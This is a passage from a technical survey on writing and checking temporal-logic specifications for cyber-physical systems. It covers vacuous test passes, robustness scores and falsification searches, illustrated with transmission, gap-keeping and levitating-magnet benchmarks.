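Participants were right more often than wrong on valid specifications, but wrong more often than right on specifications that allowed a losing plan. Both differences were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations). Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped once they found one plan that satisfied the specification and won, when the correct procedure is to look for a plan that satisfies it and loses. The specifications that allowed a losing plan matter most for specification adequacy, because each one permits behaviour that nobody wants.

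Participants who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 people who called themselves familiar were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. Among the other 49, confidence was slightly higher for correct answers, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Participants made slightly more errors on longer and more deeply nested specifications, but this effect was not significant either.

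The study's figures may not generalize. The game was new to all the participants, including the experts, who usually write specifications and seldom audit them. Thirteen people are a small sample for judging expertise, and the familiarity ratings were self-reported, though the researchers lowered some after reading the participants' explanations. The invalid cases were of two kinds in unequal numbers, so a single accuracy figure for "invalid" would mix two different tasks. The lack of a significant difference between formats does not prove that they are equally good. Siu and colleagues do not apply the 45% figure to people who validate real robots. An engineer who knows the plant well may do better, but also faces longer specifications and systems that move in more complicated ways than pieces on a grid.

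### Reading a formula and writing one

Siu's participants judged formulas that somebody else had written. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) compared reading formulas with writing them, using linear temporal logic, which has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no thresholds or time limits. The project began after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to the logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

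The study had four rounds over two years, with 90 students, 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. They made errors in all three tasks, but most often when translating English into a formula, which is the step that produces a specification.

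Some of the errors followed patterns. As Siu and colleagues summarise them, participants misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and they left out "eventually" or "always" or added one that the English did not contain. The gap-keeping formula shows what a missing "always" does:

gap < 20 implies eventually(0, 3) speed < 10

Without the outer operator, a monitor evaluates the formula only at time zero. The gap at that time is 40 metres in all three invented traces, so all three score 20, including the one in which the car brakes too late.

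Greenman and colleagues distinguish a mistake, which can have any cause, from a misconception, which is a wrong idea about the logic. The students in the last round talked through their answers so that the researchers could tell the two apart. The difference affects how to prevent errors, because rechecking a formula can catch a slip in writing it, but a person with a misconception will misread it the same way again.

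The evidence that training prevents these mistakes is mixed. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in Z, a formal language for specifying software, often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification referred to familiar objects. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people to read specifications but not to interpret them correctly. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a verification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted implications correctly only 79% of the time. Siu and colleagues note that current courses include little practice in checking specifications by hand. They suggest borrowing from the training of auditors and quality inspectors, who look for cases that break a rule.

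### Scoring a translation

Language models now also translate English requirements into temporal logic. Their measured error rate depends on whether the output must match the text of a reference formula or only have the same meaning.

The transmission benchmark contains a pair that separates the two methods. One requirement is that if the engine speed stays below a threshold, the car cannot exceed a certain speed within a given time. Hoxha and colleagues write it as:

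not (eventually(0, T) speed > v and always engine speed < w)

Dokhanchi and colleagues write it as:

always(0, 30) engine speed ≤ 4500 implies always(0, 10) speed ≤ 85

With the same numbers and a 30-second trace, these formulas differ only when the engine speed is exactly at its limit, but a textual comparison would still count one of them as wrong. It would also count the misplaced "implies" as a minor error because only one symbol differs, even though that symbol makes the formula useless as a test.

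Comparing the meanings of two formulas requires a satisfiability solver, which can check whether each implies the other. The result is still unreliable if the reference formula is wrong. If a test set had used the faulty transmission formula as its reference, a translator would have scored lower for correctly writing "and".

### Three ways to catch a misstatement

Siu and colleagues propose showing people example behaviours alongside a specification, though they did not test the idea. Their re-analysis of data from Greenman and colleagues gives it some support. Greenman's participants matched single traces to formulas more reliably than Siu's participants judged whole specifications. The comparison is loose, since the trace task had two possible answers instead of three and its participants had all studied the logic. Greenman's participants also had more trouble recognising traces that violated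 a formula than traces that satisfied it, which resembles the bias in the capture-the-flag study.

A drive in which the car reaches 80 within 10 seconds and keeps its engine speed low satisfies both the faulty transmission formula and the correct one, so it doesn't expose the mistake. A parked car that satisfies the faulty formula makes the mistake obvious even to someone who cannot read temporal logic. A solver such as STLSat can construct a satisfying signal, but not necessarily one that exposes the mistake, so the engineer has to pick behaviour that should fail and check that the formula rejects it.

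In back-translation, someone who has not seen the original requirement translates the formula into English, and the writer compares the result with the requirement. This relies on the easier direction of translation, since Greenman's participants tended to do well at it. But a literal translation can preserve the mistake. The faulty transmission formula becomes "at some time in the first 10 seconds, if the speed is at least 80, the engine speed stays at or below 4500 for 30 seconds", which sounds close to what was wanted. The reader has to notice that the formula is satisfied if the speed is below 80 at any moment in those 10 seconds. The English format in Siu's experiment did not significantly improve accuracy, which also suggests that putting symbols into words is the smaller part of the problem.

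The third remedy is to have two people formalise the same requirement separately and compare the results with a solver. When the formulas differ, the solver can return a signal that satisfies one and violates the other. For the two versions of the transmission requirement, the signal from a parked car does this. Anyone who knows the requirement can then say whether a parked car should pass, without having to settle a dispute over notation.

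Separate formalisation also reveals ambiguity in the English. One ViSpec task requires that, if the speed is above 100 within 40 seconds, "within 30 seconds from time 0, engine speed should be over 3000". Dokhanchi and colleagues formalise the second part as "always" in the first 30 seconds, but "eventually" is at least as natural a reading. If engine speed starts at zero, as in the transmission benchmark, every drive that passes 100 within 40 seconds violates the "always" version.

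None of these studies measured how many errors a second formalisation would catch. It would probably catch fewer than if people's errors were independent, because many people share the same misconceptions. The survey respondent with a background in logic and the ViSpec user made the same mistake on the same requirement and wrote the same tautology. If they had been the two formalisers, the solver would have found their formulas equivalent, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed. Showing them a car that never exceeds 100 and asking whether it should pass would have exposed it.

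## Simulations that pass without testing the requirement

A formula can mean exactly what its writer intended and still go untested, as in the third of the invented gap-keeping traces, where the gap never fell below 20 metres. A trace satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced with any other formula and the trace would still satisfy the result. Here that part is the consequent, eventually(0, 3) speed < 10. Replacing it with "speed < 5" or "speed > 200" leaves the verdict unchanged.

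Nobody can try every replacement, but checking the most demanding one is enough. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman describe how to choose it, using a rule from earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi. The rule replaces the part in question with "false" if it lies under an even number of negations and with "true" if the number is odd, treating the antecedent of an implication as negated. Either replacement makes the formula harder to satisfy, so a trace that satisfies the altered formula would satisfy the formula with anything else in that place.

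For example, the requirement always (request implies eventually acknowledgement) has two such copies. Replacing the acknowledgement with "false" gives "there is never a request", and replacing the request with "true" gives "there is always a later acknowledgement". A trace without requests satisfies the first copy, so the pass did not depend on the acknowledgement.

### Traces, test suites and systems

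The idea comes from model checking, in which a program examines every behaviour of a finite model, often of a circuit. Engineers noticed that a formula could hold because its condition never arose, and they called this antecedent failure. Beer and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of the wider problem. Ball and Kupferman quote them as saying that, in their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that vacuous passes "always point to a ..." in the design, the specification or the environment.

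Ben-David, one of Beer's co-authors, later wrote *Vacuity in practice* with Copty and colleagues. They cite studies in which the people verifying a system did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and they complain that some definitions make users wait a long time for results that do not interest them.

Ball and Kupferman extended the idea to testing, where it has two cases that need different responses. In the table, "the same part" means a part of the formula that one can replace without changing any verdict.

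| Level | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | the trace satisfies the formula, and some part is replaceable | try another input |
| A test suite (weak vacuity) | every trace in the suite passes, and the same part is replaceable in all of them | add tests, or look for strong vacuity |
| A system (strong vacuity) | every trace the system can produce passes, and the same part is replaceable in all of them | re-examine the system and the formula |

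An inherently vacuous formula extends the list to all systems, as *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows.

Model checking can establish strong vacuity because it covers every behaviour, but a falsification campaign can only reveal weak vacuity. One simulation with a gap below 20 metres shows that the closed loop can reach such a gap, but a thousand simulations with larger gaps do not prove that it can't.

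Ball and Kupferman give an example in which checking for weak vacuity exposes a bug that ordinary test coverage misses. A circuit must acknowledge each request immediately or within the next two steps. Three short input sequences cover all of the circuit's transitions, and the circuit meets the requirement on each sequence. A monitor runs beside the circuit to check the requirement, moving between a few states according to whether a request is pending. None of the three sequences uses the monitor's transition for an acknowledgement that arrives two steps after a request, with no new request at that moment.

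No test sequence could use this transition, because the circuit issues acknowledgements only when a request is present. A lone request that the circuit does not acknowledge at once therefore never gets an answer. An engineer who asks why the transition went unused would try a single request followed by silence, and the circuit would fail that test. Finding unused transitions takes very little computation if the monitor is deterministic, since the program only has to mark each transition as the tests use it.

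### Checking one trace for a failed antecedent

Dokhanchi and colleagues extended vacuity to formulas with time limits. Their check applies to request-response formulas in which the consequent begins with a temporal operator, so that the system has time to respond. For each implication, it tests whether the antecedent was ever true during its effective interval, the period in which its value can affect the value of the whole formula.

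1. Give the whole formula the interval from 0 to 0, because only its value at time zero counts.
2. Work down through the formula. "Not", "and", "or" and "implies" pass their interval on to their parts unchanged.
3. "Always" and "eventually" add their own limits before passing it on. If always(a, b) has the interval from l to u, its contents get the interval from l + a to u + b.
4. For each implication, build the formula "the antecedent is false throughout its effective interval" and evaluate it on the trace. If the trace satisfies this formula, report the implication as vacuous.

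The program must leave implications as they are. If it rewrote them as disjunctions first, it could no longer identify the antecedent.

In the gap-keeping formula, the antecedent "gap < 20" sits under always(0, 20), so its effective interval is 0 to 20 seconds. The check therefore evaluates always(0, 20) gap ≥ 20. The first two traces violate this formula because the gap is 17 metres at 12 seconds. The third satisfies it because the gap never falls below 27 metres, so the check reports that trace as vacuous. The simulation lasts 23 seconds, so a program that searched the whole trace for small gaps could give a different result. If the gap first fell below 20 metres at 21 seconds, that program would count the requirement as tested, although the formula checks for small gaps only up to 20 seconds.

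Nested implications need more care. Dokhanchi and colleagues use this formula, in which b, c and d are events:

always(1, 2) (eventually(3, 5) b implies always(4, 6) (c implies eventually(0, 2) d))

| Antecedent | Limits added on the way down | Effective interval | Vacuous if |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually(3, 5) b | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | b does not occur from 4 to 7 seconds |
| c | 1 to 2, then 4 to 6 | 5 to 8 | c does not occur from 5 to 8 seconds |

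If b occurs at 5 seconds and c never does, the program reports only the inner implication. The trace triggers the condition on b but does not test whether d follows c.

The check takes little compute, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of implications, the length of the formula and the length of the trace. It also works on stored traces, so an engineer can apply it to earlier campaigns without running new simulations.

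### Eleven useful drives out of 2,000

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the check to the simulated automatic transmission. They generated drives with S-TaLiRo, a MATLAB toolbox that uses stochastic optimisation to search for violations, and counted the drives in which the antecedent never held.

| Requirement | What the antecedent needs | Vacuous drives | All drives | Remaining drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
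| No shift from second gear to first and back within 2.5 seconds | a shift from second gear to first | 1,989 | 2,000 | 11 |
| No shift out of first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it | a shift into first gear | 1,994 | 2,000 | 6 |
| If the engine speed never exceeds 4500, the speed does not exceed 85 in the first 10 seconds | engine speed at or below 4500 for 30 seconds | 97 | 307 | 210 |
| The requirement with the misplaced "implies" | speed of at least 80 at some time in the first 10 seconds | 1,996 | 2,000 | 4 |

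Suppose a correct version of the first requirement had held in all 2,000 drives. The report "2,000 tests passed" would have been true, but only 11 of those drives contained a shift from second gear to first. If each of the 11 contained one, and the transmission mishandled one such shift in ten, the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.9 to the power of 11, or about 31%. A reader who assumed that all 2,000 drives were relevant would put that chance at practically zero.

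The misplaced windows in the first two printed formulas do not affect the counts, since the check evaluates only the antecedents. The shares do not measure how often a real driver shifts down, because an optimiser chose the drives. Dokhanchi and colleagues do not explain why the third campaign has only 307 simulations, though the search may have stopped at its first violation.

The third row also shows that a trace can pass the check while barely testing the transmission. A car that idles for 30 seconds keeps its engine speed below 4500 and its own speed below 85, so the check counts the drive as non-vacuous, although almost any transmission would satisfy the requirement on it. The drives that could reveal a fault are those that accelerate as hard as possible without exceeding 4500, and the check doesn't distinguish them from idling.

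### Vacuous passes that the antecedent check misses

The last row of the table is misleading, because all 2,000 drives were vacuous. The formula is:

eventually(0, 10) (speed ≥ 80 implies always(0, 30) engine speed ≤ 4500)

The check tests whether the speed reached 80 in the first 10 seconds, and in four drives it did. But a car that starts from rest already satisfies the formula at time zero, so in those four drives, too, the formula would still hold if any other condition replaced the limit on engine speed.

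One of the competition's current requirements for its line of five cars has the same structure. From every moment in the first 72 seconds, an implication about the gaps between cars must hold at some moment within the next 8 seconds. A trace can satisfy this without testing the consequent if the antecedent fails at least once in every 8-second stretch. Even so, the antecedent may be true for most of the simulation, in which case the check of Dokhanchi and colleagues would report nothing.

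The check can also miss a vacuous pass in a nested formula. In the example with b, c and d, suppose b occurs only at 4.2 seconds and c only at 7.5. The outer antecedent is then true from 1 to 1.2 seconds, so c matters only from 5 to 7.2 seconds. Since c came too late, the trace did not test whether d follows. But the program lists no failed antecedent, because 7.5 lies within the effective interval from 5 to 8.

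The replacement rule from model checking handles all these cases. The tester replaces the consequent with "false", leaves the rest of the formula unchanged, and evaluates the result on the trace. For the misplaced "implies", this gives eventually(0, 10) speed < 80, which every drive from rest satisfies. For the gap-keeping formula, it gives always(0, 20) gap ≥ 20, the same formula as before. The two methods agree whenever a single implication is directly under "always", which is the most common form of a request-response requirement.

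Dokhanchi and colleagues concluded that removing every literal in turn, as the test for inherent vacuity does, cannot distinguish a useful trace from a useless one. They state as a theorem that if a formula contains "or" once its implications are rewritten, every trace that satisfies it also satisfies some copy with one literal removed. For example, the third transmission requirement can be rewritten as "the engine speed exceeds 4500 at some time, or the speed stays at or below 85 for the first 10 seconds". A trace needs to satisfy only one side, so the other can always be removed. Even the ideal test, hard driving that keeps the engine just under 4500 and the car just under 85, counts as vacuous.

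The theorem is too broad, though. Its proof looks at a single moment, and under "always" a trace may rely on one side of the "or" at some moments and on the other side later. The second gap-keeping trace does this. It relies on the large gap at the start and on the low speed from 12 seconds on, and it satisfies neither of the copies with a literal removed:

- always(0, 20) gap ≥ 20 fails at 12 seconds, when the gap is 17 metres.
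- always(0, 20) eventually(0, 3) speed < 10 fails at time zero, when the car is travelling at 25 metres per second.

Literal removal is still a poor test for a single trace of this formula. For example, a car might crawl through a traffic jam at 7 metres per second, 15 metres behind the next car. The antecedent and consequent both hold throughout, so the trace tests the requirement at every moment. But because the car is always slow, the trace also satisfies the copy of the formula without the gap condition, and literal removal would flag it as vacuous.

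The same procedure makes more sense across a test suite, because different traces can depend on different literals. A fast drive with a high engine speed satisfies the third transmission requirement only through the engine literal, and a gentle drive satisfies it only through the speed literal, so neither literal can be removed when the suite includes both drives. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi noted that Kupferman and Vardi had called for this closer examination of formulas but had not addressed whether it was practical or useful.

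Dokhanchi and colleagues also remove literals from a satisfied formula to find which side of an "or" made it true, so that the search can aim at that side. For a violated formula, the engineer instead replaces literals with "true". If "eventually (*a* and eventually *b*)" fails but holds once *a* is replaced with "true", then *a* was missing.

### Antecedents that a good controller prevents

A vacuous pass is easiest to interpret when the antecedent depends only on the inputs. The competition's fuel-control requirement applies after a sharp throttle change, from below 8.8 to above 40 or the reverse, and the search chooses the throttle. If a trace contains no such change between 11 and 50 seconds, it passes vacuously because of the inputs the search chose, regardless of what the controller does.

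Such traces are common. If the throttle's ten segments are equally long and a program draws each value independently and uniformly from the permitted range, about 53% of the inputs contain no sharp change in the relevant period. Uniform random sampling found no violation in any of ten runs, whereas the tool ForeSee found one in every run, after 2.5 simulations on average. Vacuous samples cannot account for all of that difference, because nearly half of the samples did test the requirement.

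The gap-keeping formula is harder to interpret, because the distance to the car ahead depends on both cars. A controller that brakes early may never let the gap fall below 20 metres, in which case it passes vacuously because it drives well.

The competition's levitating-magnet benchmark has the same difficulty. Written as a formula, its requirement is:

always(1, 37) (error > tolerance implies eventually(0, 2) always(0, 1) error < tolerance)

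The network controls the magnet, and the error is the magnet's distance from a reference position that the search chooses between 1 and 3. The antecedent's effective interval runs from 1 to 37 seconds, so a trace is vacuous if the error stays within the tolerance throughout. A controller that always kept the error within the tolerance would make every trace vacuous. By this definition its campaign would be worthless, even though the controller would be doing what an engineer wants.

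Replacing the consequent with "false" always produces a stronger formula, so a vacuous trace has satisfied a stricter requirement than the one under test. For the magnet, the stricter requirement is that the error never exceeds the tolerance, and for the car that the gap never falls below 20 metres. A controller that meets it under demanding inputs has done well, and the engineer should report the stricter formula as the result. But the trace does not show whether the controller recovers after something has gone wrong. This may matter more for a learned controller, because a network trained on good driving has seen few small gaps, so its behaviour at 15 metres is hard to predict from its training.

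Verifiers can therefore take vacuity seriously and still dismiss some cases, as Ben-David found they do. A vacuous pass is a defect of the test if the inputs were too mild to challenge any controller, but it is partial evidence that the controller is good if the inputs were demanding.

### Telling merit from a lack of stimulus

One way to check for vacuity is to look at the signals the controller cannot influence. In one version of the magnet benchmark's inputs, the reference consists of exactly three constant segments. When the reference jumps, the magnet has not yet moved, so for an instant the error equals the size of the jump, whatever the controller does. For references from 1 to 3 the tolerance ranges from 0.035 to 0.095, so any jump larger than 0.095 makes the antecedent true. If each segment's value is uniformly random, fewer than one input in a hundred has no such jump, so vacuity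 is not a plausible explanation when a controller passes many tests of this kind. Khandait and colleagues also report violations, which are possible only if the antecedent was true, so at least some tests of the benchmark's network were not vacuous.

The other version of the inputs also allows the reference to change smoothly, and then merit matters. Suppose for simplicity that the magnet follows the reference with a fixed delay, and that the reference rises steadily from 1 to 3 between the 10th and 30th seconds:

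- With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the error reaches 0.03 and never exceeds the tolerance. The pass is vacuous, and the controller earned it.
- With a delay of 1 second, the error reaches 0.1 and stays above the tolerance until the reference stops rising. The trace violates the requirement.
- With a constant reference and a magnet that starts in position, both controllers pass vacuously, and the trace cannot distinguish them.

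The competition's tables list how often each tool found a violation and how many simulations it needed, but not how many of the passing traces were vacuous. A reader therefore has to reason about vacuity from the permitted inputs.

The contrast between the fast and the slow magnet suggests a general test in which the same input is replayed with a worse controller. If the antecedent becomes true, the input was strong enough to test the requirement, and the original controller prevented the antecedent from becoming true. If the antecedent stays false, the input was too mild.

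For a car, the obvious worse controller is one that never brakes. The table applies it to the third gap-keeping trace and to a new invented trace, in which the lead car slows as in the second trace but a more cautious controller slows from 25 to 12 metres per second by the 9th second. Gaps are in metres, and speeds change evenly between samples.

| Time (s) | Third trace | Same lead car, speed held at 25 | Cautious controller | Same lead car, speed held at 25 |
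|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 38 | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 27.5 |
| 9 | 31 | 31 | 32.5 | collision |
| 12 | 28 | 26.5 | 32 | |
| 15 | 27 | 22.5 | 31 | |
| 18 | 29 | 21.5 | 31 | |

Both original traces are vacuous, because neither gap falls below 20 metres. In the third trace, a car that never brakes would also have stayed more than 20 metres away, so the controller passed without needing to brake. The cautious controller passed vacuously because it reacted early. Without braking, its car would have hit the lead car before the 9th second.

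When the test is replayed with a worse controller, the lead car must follow a fixed script, or it would react to that controller and change the input. The result also depends on which worse controller is used. A controller that does nothing suits a car on a straight road, but an upright pole falls on any input if nothing holds it, so every test of a pole-balancing controller would count as a stimulus. An older or deliberately slowed version of the same controller makes a fairer comparison there.

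To find out how the cautious controller behaves at a short distance, the engineer has to create a small gap that the controller cannot avoid. The simulation can start with the cars 18 metres apart, or another car can cut in. The antecedent is then true from the start or from the cut-in, whatever the controller did before, and the simulation tests the braking that the requirement was written to check.

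## Why robustness values hide untested passes, and searches that correct for it

The robustness of a request-response formula does not show whether a trace tested anything. The formula is an implication, so its score is the larger of the distance from triggering (how far the antecedent is from becoming true) and the response margin (by how much the consequent holds).

### Two measurements in one number

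When the formula holds at a moment, the score is the larger of the two numbers, even if that number has nothing to do with the controller's response. When the formula fails, both numbers are negative, and the larger one corresponds to the smaller change that would make the formula hold. That change may be a better response, or it may be a different test in which the antecedent is never true.

This is not always harmful. If the distance from triggering sets the score, a search that lowers the score also brings the trace closer to triggering the antecedent, as it should. But the two numbers often have different units. The gap-keeping formula compares a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second. If the engineer instead records speed in kilometres per hour and changes the limit from 10 to 36, the formula's meaning and every verdict stay the same, but the scores of the three invented traces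 change.

| Trace | Robustness, speed in m/s | Robustness, speed in km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes too late | −3 | −5 |
| The car brakes in time | 2 | 7.2 |
| The gap never falls below 20 metres | 7 | 7 |

The untested pass has the best score only when speed is measured in metres per second. Changing the unit also moves the worst moment of the late-braking trace from 12 seconds to 15.

### Declaring which signals are inputs

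Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues, in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, separate the two measurements. The engineer declares which signals are inputs, set by the environment, and which are outputs, produced by the system. A program then computes two scores:

- Output robustness measures how far the outputs could change, with the inputs fixed, before the verdict changed.
- Input vacuity measures how far the inputs could change while still deciding the verdict on their own, whatever the outputs did.

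Both scores use the standard rules for "and", "or", "always" and "eventually". They differ only in how they treat a single comparison.

| Comparison | Value for output robustness | Value for input vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| contains only inputs | plus infinity if true, minus infinity if false | the usual margin |
| contains an output | the usual margin | 0 |

If the antecedent concerns only inputs, the implication has infinite output robustness whenever the antecedent is false. The minimum over time therefore depends only on the moments that tested the system. If there are none, the output robustness of the whole trace is infinite.

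In one example, a request means that one signal is at 4 or more, and a grant means that another signal is at 4 or more. Every request must lead to a grant within 2 time units:

always (request ≥ 4 implies eventually(0, 2) grant ≥ 4)

In the trace, the requests peak at 5 and the grant signal never rises above 1. At the peak of a request, the distance from triggering is −1 and the response margin is −3, so the standard robustness is −1, the larger of the two. This value reflects only how far the request signal would have to drop to no longer count as a request. A better system whose grant signal reached 2.5 would also score −1, but its output robustness would be −1.5 instead of −3.

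In another trace, the request signal never rises above 2. The output robustness is infinite because no change to the grant signal could make the trace violate the formula. The input vacuity is 2, so the pass stays vacuous under any change smaller than 2 to the request signal.

Taken together, the two scores classify a trace. In the table, k stands for any number that is not negative.

| Output robustness | Input vacuity | Meaning |
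|---|---|---|
| plus infinity | k | The trace satisfies the formula vacuously. |
| k | 0 | The trace satisfies the formula and tests it. |
| −k | 0 | The outputs violate the formula. |
| minus infinity | −k | The inputs violate the formula, whatever the outputs do. |

A request-response formula about inputs and outputs does not normally produce the last combination, because a good enough response would satisfy the formula. The combination can arise if the formula also restricts the inputs, for example by requiring that requests never exceed 6, and the fault is then in the test. If both scores are exactly zero, the trace may satisfy or violate the formula.

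### A pass that looks like a response

Ferrère and colleagues also used a public model of an engine whose controller regulates the ratio of air to fuel. Their requirement applies from the 10th second. Whenever the pedal angle rises by more than 10 degrees within a tenth of a second, the ratio must stay within 0.147 (1%) of 14.7 for the next 2 seconds. In one trace, the pedal steps from 0 to 9.95 degrees and the ratio peaks at 14.767.

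| Measure | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | 0.08 | the allowed deviation of 0.147, minus the actual 0.067 |
| Output robustness | infinity | no step is larger than 10 degrees |
| Input vacuity | 0.05 | 10 degrees, minus the actual 9.95 |

The requirement never applied to this trace, which would have passed even if the air-fuel ratio had risen to 20. The standard score still comes from that ratio, so it looks like a measurement of the controller's response. An engineer therefore cannot detect a vacuous pass by checking whether an output set the score.

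Ferrère and colleagues' program also marks the signal and the moment that determine a robustness value. In a trace with an output robustness of −0.203, it marks the moment when the ratio reached 15.05. The deviation was then 0.35, which is 0.203 more than the requirement allows.

### Degrees, revolutions and an on/off flag

A change of units can affect a search on the same engine. Ferrère and colleagues ran two searches with a limit of 100 iterations, one minimising standard robustness and the other output robustness. Both started from a pedal step of 10.1 degrees, which triggers the requirement. With the pedal measured in degrees, the two scores coincided, and both searches found the same violation.

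Expressing the pedal angle in revolutions turned the 10-degree threshold into about 0.028. The search on standard robustness then got a score of 0.028 in all 100 iterations and found no violation. The search on output robustness found one after 88 iterations.

The plateau comes from the moments when the pedal is still and the distance from triggering is the whole threshold. Measured in degrees, the threshold is 10, far above any possible response margin, so the smallest value over time came from the air-fuel ratio after a step. Measured in revolutions, it is 0.028, and the smallest value came from a still pedal, however large the steps were. A violation would still have produced a negative score, but the scores gave the search no guidance towards one. Ferrère and colleagues show one run of each search, so the experiment demonstrates the plateau better than it measures the advantage of output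 robustness.

Their other system is an industrial model of the air supply in a hydrogen fuel cell for cars, with almost 4,000 blocks and 400 states. One of its 23 requirements is that a response signal must be at or above a reference whenever a flag is on. The flag depends on a request signal and can only be on or off. Standard robustness was therefore 0.5 for every pass and −0.5 for every violation, and did not show how close the response came to the reference. Output robustness did vary with the response.

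Neither search found a violation of this requirement, although Ferrère and colleagues analyse one elsewhere in the paper. Both searches used a fixed input and varied three parameters that affect the controller. The search on output robustness seemed to need fewer random restarts, but the experiment does not show that it finds more faults.

### Antecedents that are not inputs

Declaring inputs and outputs does not by itself solve the gap-keeping case, because the gap and the speed both depend on the controller. If both are declared as outputs, output robustness is the same as standard robustness. The trace in which the gap never falls below 20 metres still scores 7 and has an input vacuity of 0, so it would count as a real test under the table above.

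Ferrère and colleagues acknowledge that antecedents often depend on outputs, and they describe input vacuity as a complement to checking whether the antecedent ever held. Their language also allows signals that are neither inputs nor outputs. If the engineer declares only the speed as an output, the three gap-keeping traces have output robustness of −3, 3 and infinity, which separates the untested pass from the other two.

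An infinite score shows that a trace is vacuous, but it cannot guide a search because it is the same whether the smallest gap in the trace is 21 metres or 200 metres. To make the antecedent true, a search needs a score that falls as the gap shrinks.

### Triggering the antecedent first

Dokhanchi, Yaghoubi and colleagues divide the search into two stages in *Vacuity aware falsification for MTL request-response specifications* (2017). Metric temporal logic (MTL) is closely related to STL.

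1. Search for the first part of an input that makes the antecedent true.
2. Keep that part and vary the rest of the input, looking for a trace on which the consequent fails.

The same researchers tested the method on the competition's fuel-control requirement in *ARCH-COMP17 Category Report* (2017). The requirement limits the error in the air-fuel ratio after a sharp throttle change. They looked for the throttle change in the first half of the 50-second simulation and left the second half for the violation. They compared uniform random sampling with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck. They ran each combination 50 times, with up to 100 simulations per run.

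| Search | Runs that found a violation | Average simulations in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random, ordinary | 7 of 50 | 52 |
| Uniform random, two-stage | 9 of 50 | 63 |
| Simulated annealing, ordinary | 9 of 50 | 50 |
| Simulated annealing, two-stage | 29 of 50 | 39 |
| Simulated annealing, forced pulses | 4 of 50 | 55 |

In the last row, every input was a single pulse in which the throttle rose sharply and fell back within 5 seconds, so the antecedent was true in every simulation. If rare triggering had been the main obstacle, this search should have done best, but it did worst. Dokhanchi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the consequent.

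The scores of the unsuccessful runs support them. The lowest robustness in those runs averaged between 0.0009 and 0.0016, depending on the search. These small values almost certainly come from the error signal, because the throttle distances are in degrees. The searches had triggered the requirement and, on average, brought the error to about 80% or more of the allowed value, but did not exceed it. Dokhanchi and colleagues had already reduced the allowed error to 0.008 to make a violation feasible, and the example they print violates the requirement by only 0.00006.

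The reason two-stage annealing did so well is less clear. Its rise from 9 runs to 29 is too large to be chance, whereas the rise from 7 to 9 for random sampling could be. Dokhanchi and colleagues point out that the violation must come within 5 seconds of the throttle change, so an early change might not leave more time to find one. The forced pulses may have suffered from a narrow choice of inputs. A single pulse contains only two sharp changes, always in the same order, and according to the report, frequent changes make violations easier to find.

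The two-stage method should help most when satisfying the antecedent is the main difficulty, as with the transmission's rare downshifts. The 2017 report covers only fuel control, so it does not test this.

*Falsification of Conditional Safety Properties for Cyber-Physical Systems with Gaussian Process Regression* (Akazaki, 2016) uses Gaussian process regression to find inputs that trigger the antecedent. This statistical method predicts the results of untried inputs from past simulations and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. According to Ferrère and colleagues, Akazaki uses it to estimate the region of the input space where the antecedent holds with high probability. The search can then concentrate on that region. The estimate is most useful when the antecedent depends on the simulated system, because a program can check a condition on the inputs alone without running a simulation.

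### Building the trigger into the input

When the antecedent concerns only the inputs, a program can generate inputs that satisfy it by construction. *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification* (Prabhu and Savaliya) extends STL so that the antecedent can name a class of signals, such as short pulses or sine waves. For example, a formula might require that, whenever a pulse lasting at most 2 seconds starts between times 3 and 10 seconds, an output condition hold at some time from 3 to 7 seconds after the pulse starts.

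The input generator produces only signals that contain such a pulse, so vacuous traces, which would score infinity, cannot arise. The score is the lowest response margin over the moments when a pulse triggers the requirement, and the antecedent no longer contributes to it. The engineer also no longer has to describe a sine wave in temporal logic, which Prabhu and Savaliya call cumbersome and error-prone.

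They also shorten the part of the input that the search varies. Their heuristic varies the input only within a window as long as the system's settling time, which is how long the system takes to come to rest after a sudden change in its input. The search also chooses where to place the window. In an 80-second simulation with one control point every 2 seconds, the search would otherwise have to choose 41 values. If the settling time is 20 seconds, the heuristic needs 22 control points.

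A generator that guarantees the antecedent can still leave out most of the inputs that cause violations, as the forced pulses of 2017 show. A generator that chooses only the lead car's acceleration also cannot guarantee an antecedent that depends on the controller, such as a small gap.

### Adding scores instead of taking the larger

The standard rule for "or" uses only the larger of its two numbers. In the trace with the 9.95-degree step, the response margin of 0.08 sets the score at the moment of the step. If the step grew to 9.99 degrees and the ratio hardly changed, the score would stay at about 0.08, even though the input would be closer to a real test.

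Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, use rules in which both parts count. When x and y are positive margins:

- "Or" adds them, giving x + y.
- "And" gives 1/(1/x + 1/y), a value below both margins and close to the smaller one if they differ greatly.
- "Always" applies the rule for "and" across all the samples, with an adjustment for the time between them.

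For implication, a constant k also multiplies the distance from triggering, so the search gains more from making the antecedent true than from reducing the response margin. With k = 10, the 9.95-degree step scores 10 × 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.58 at that moment. A 9.99-degree step with the same response would score 0.18. Once the antecedent is true and the consequent holds, only the response margin counts.

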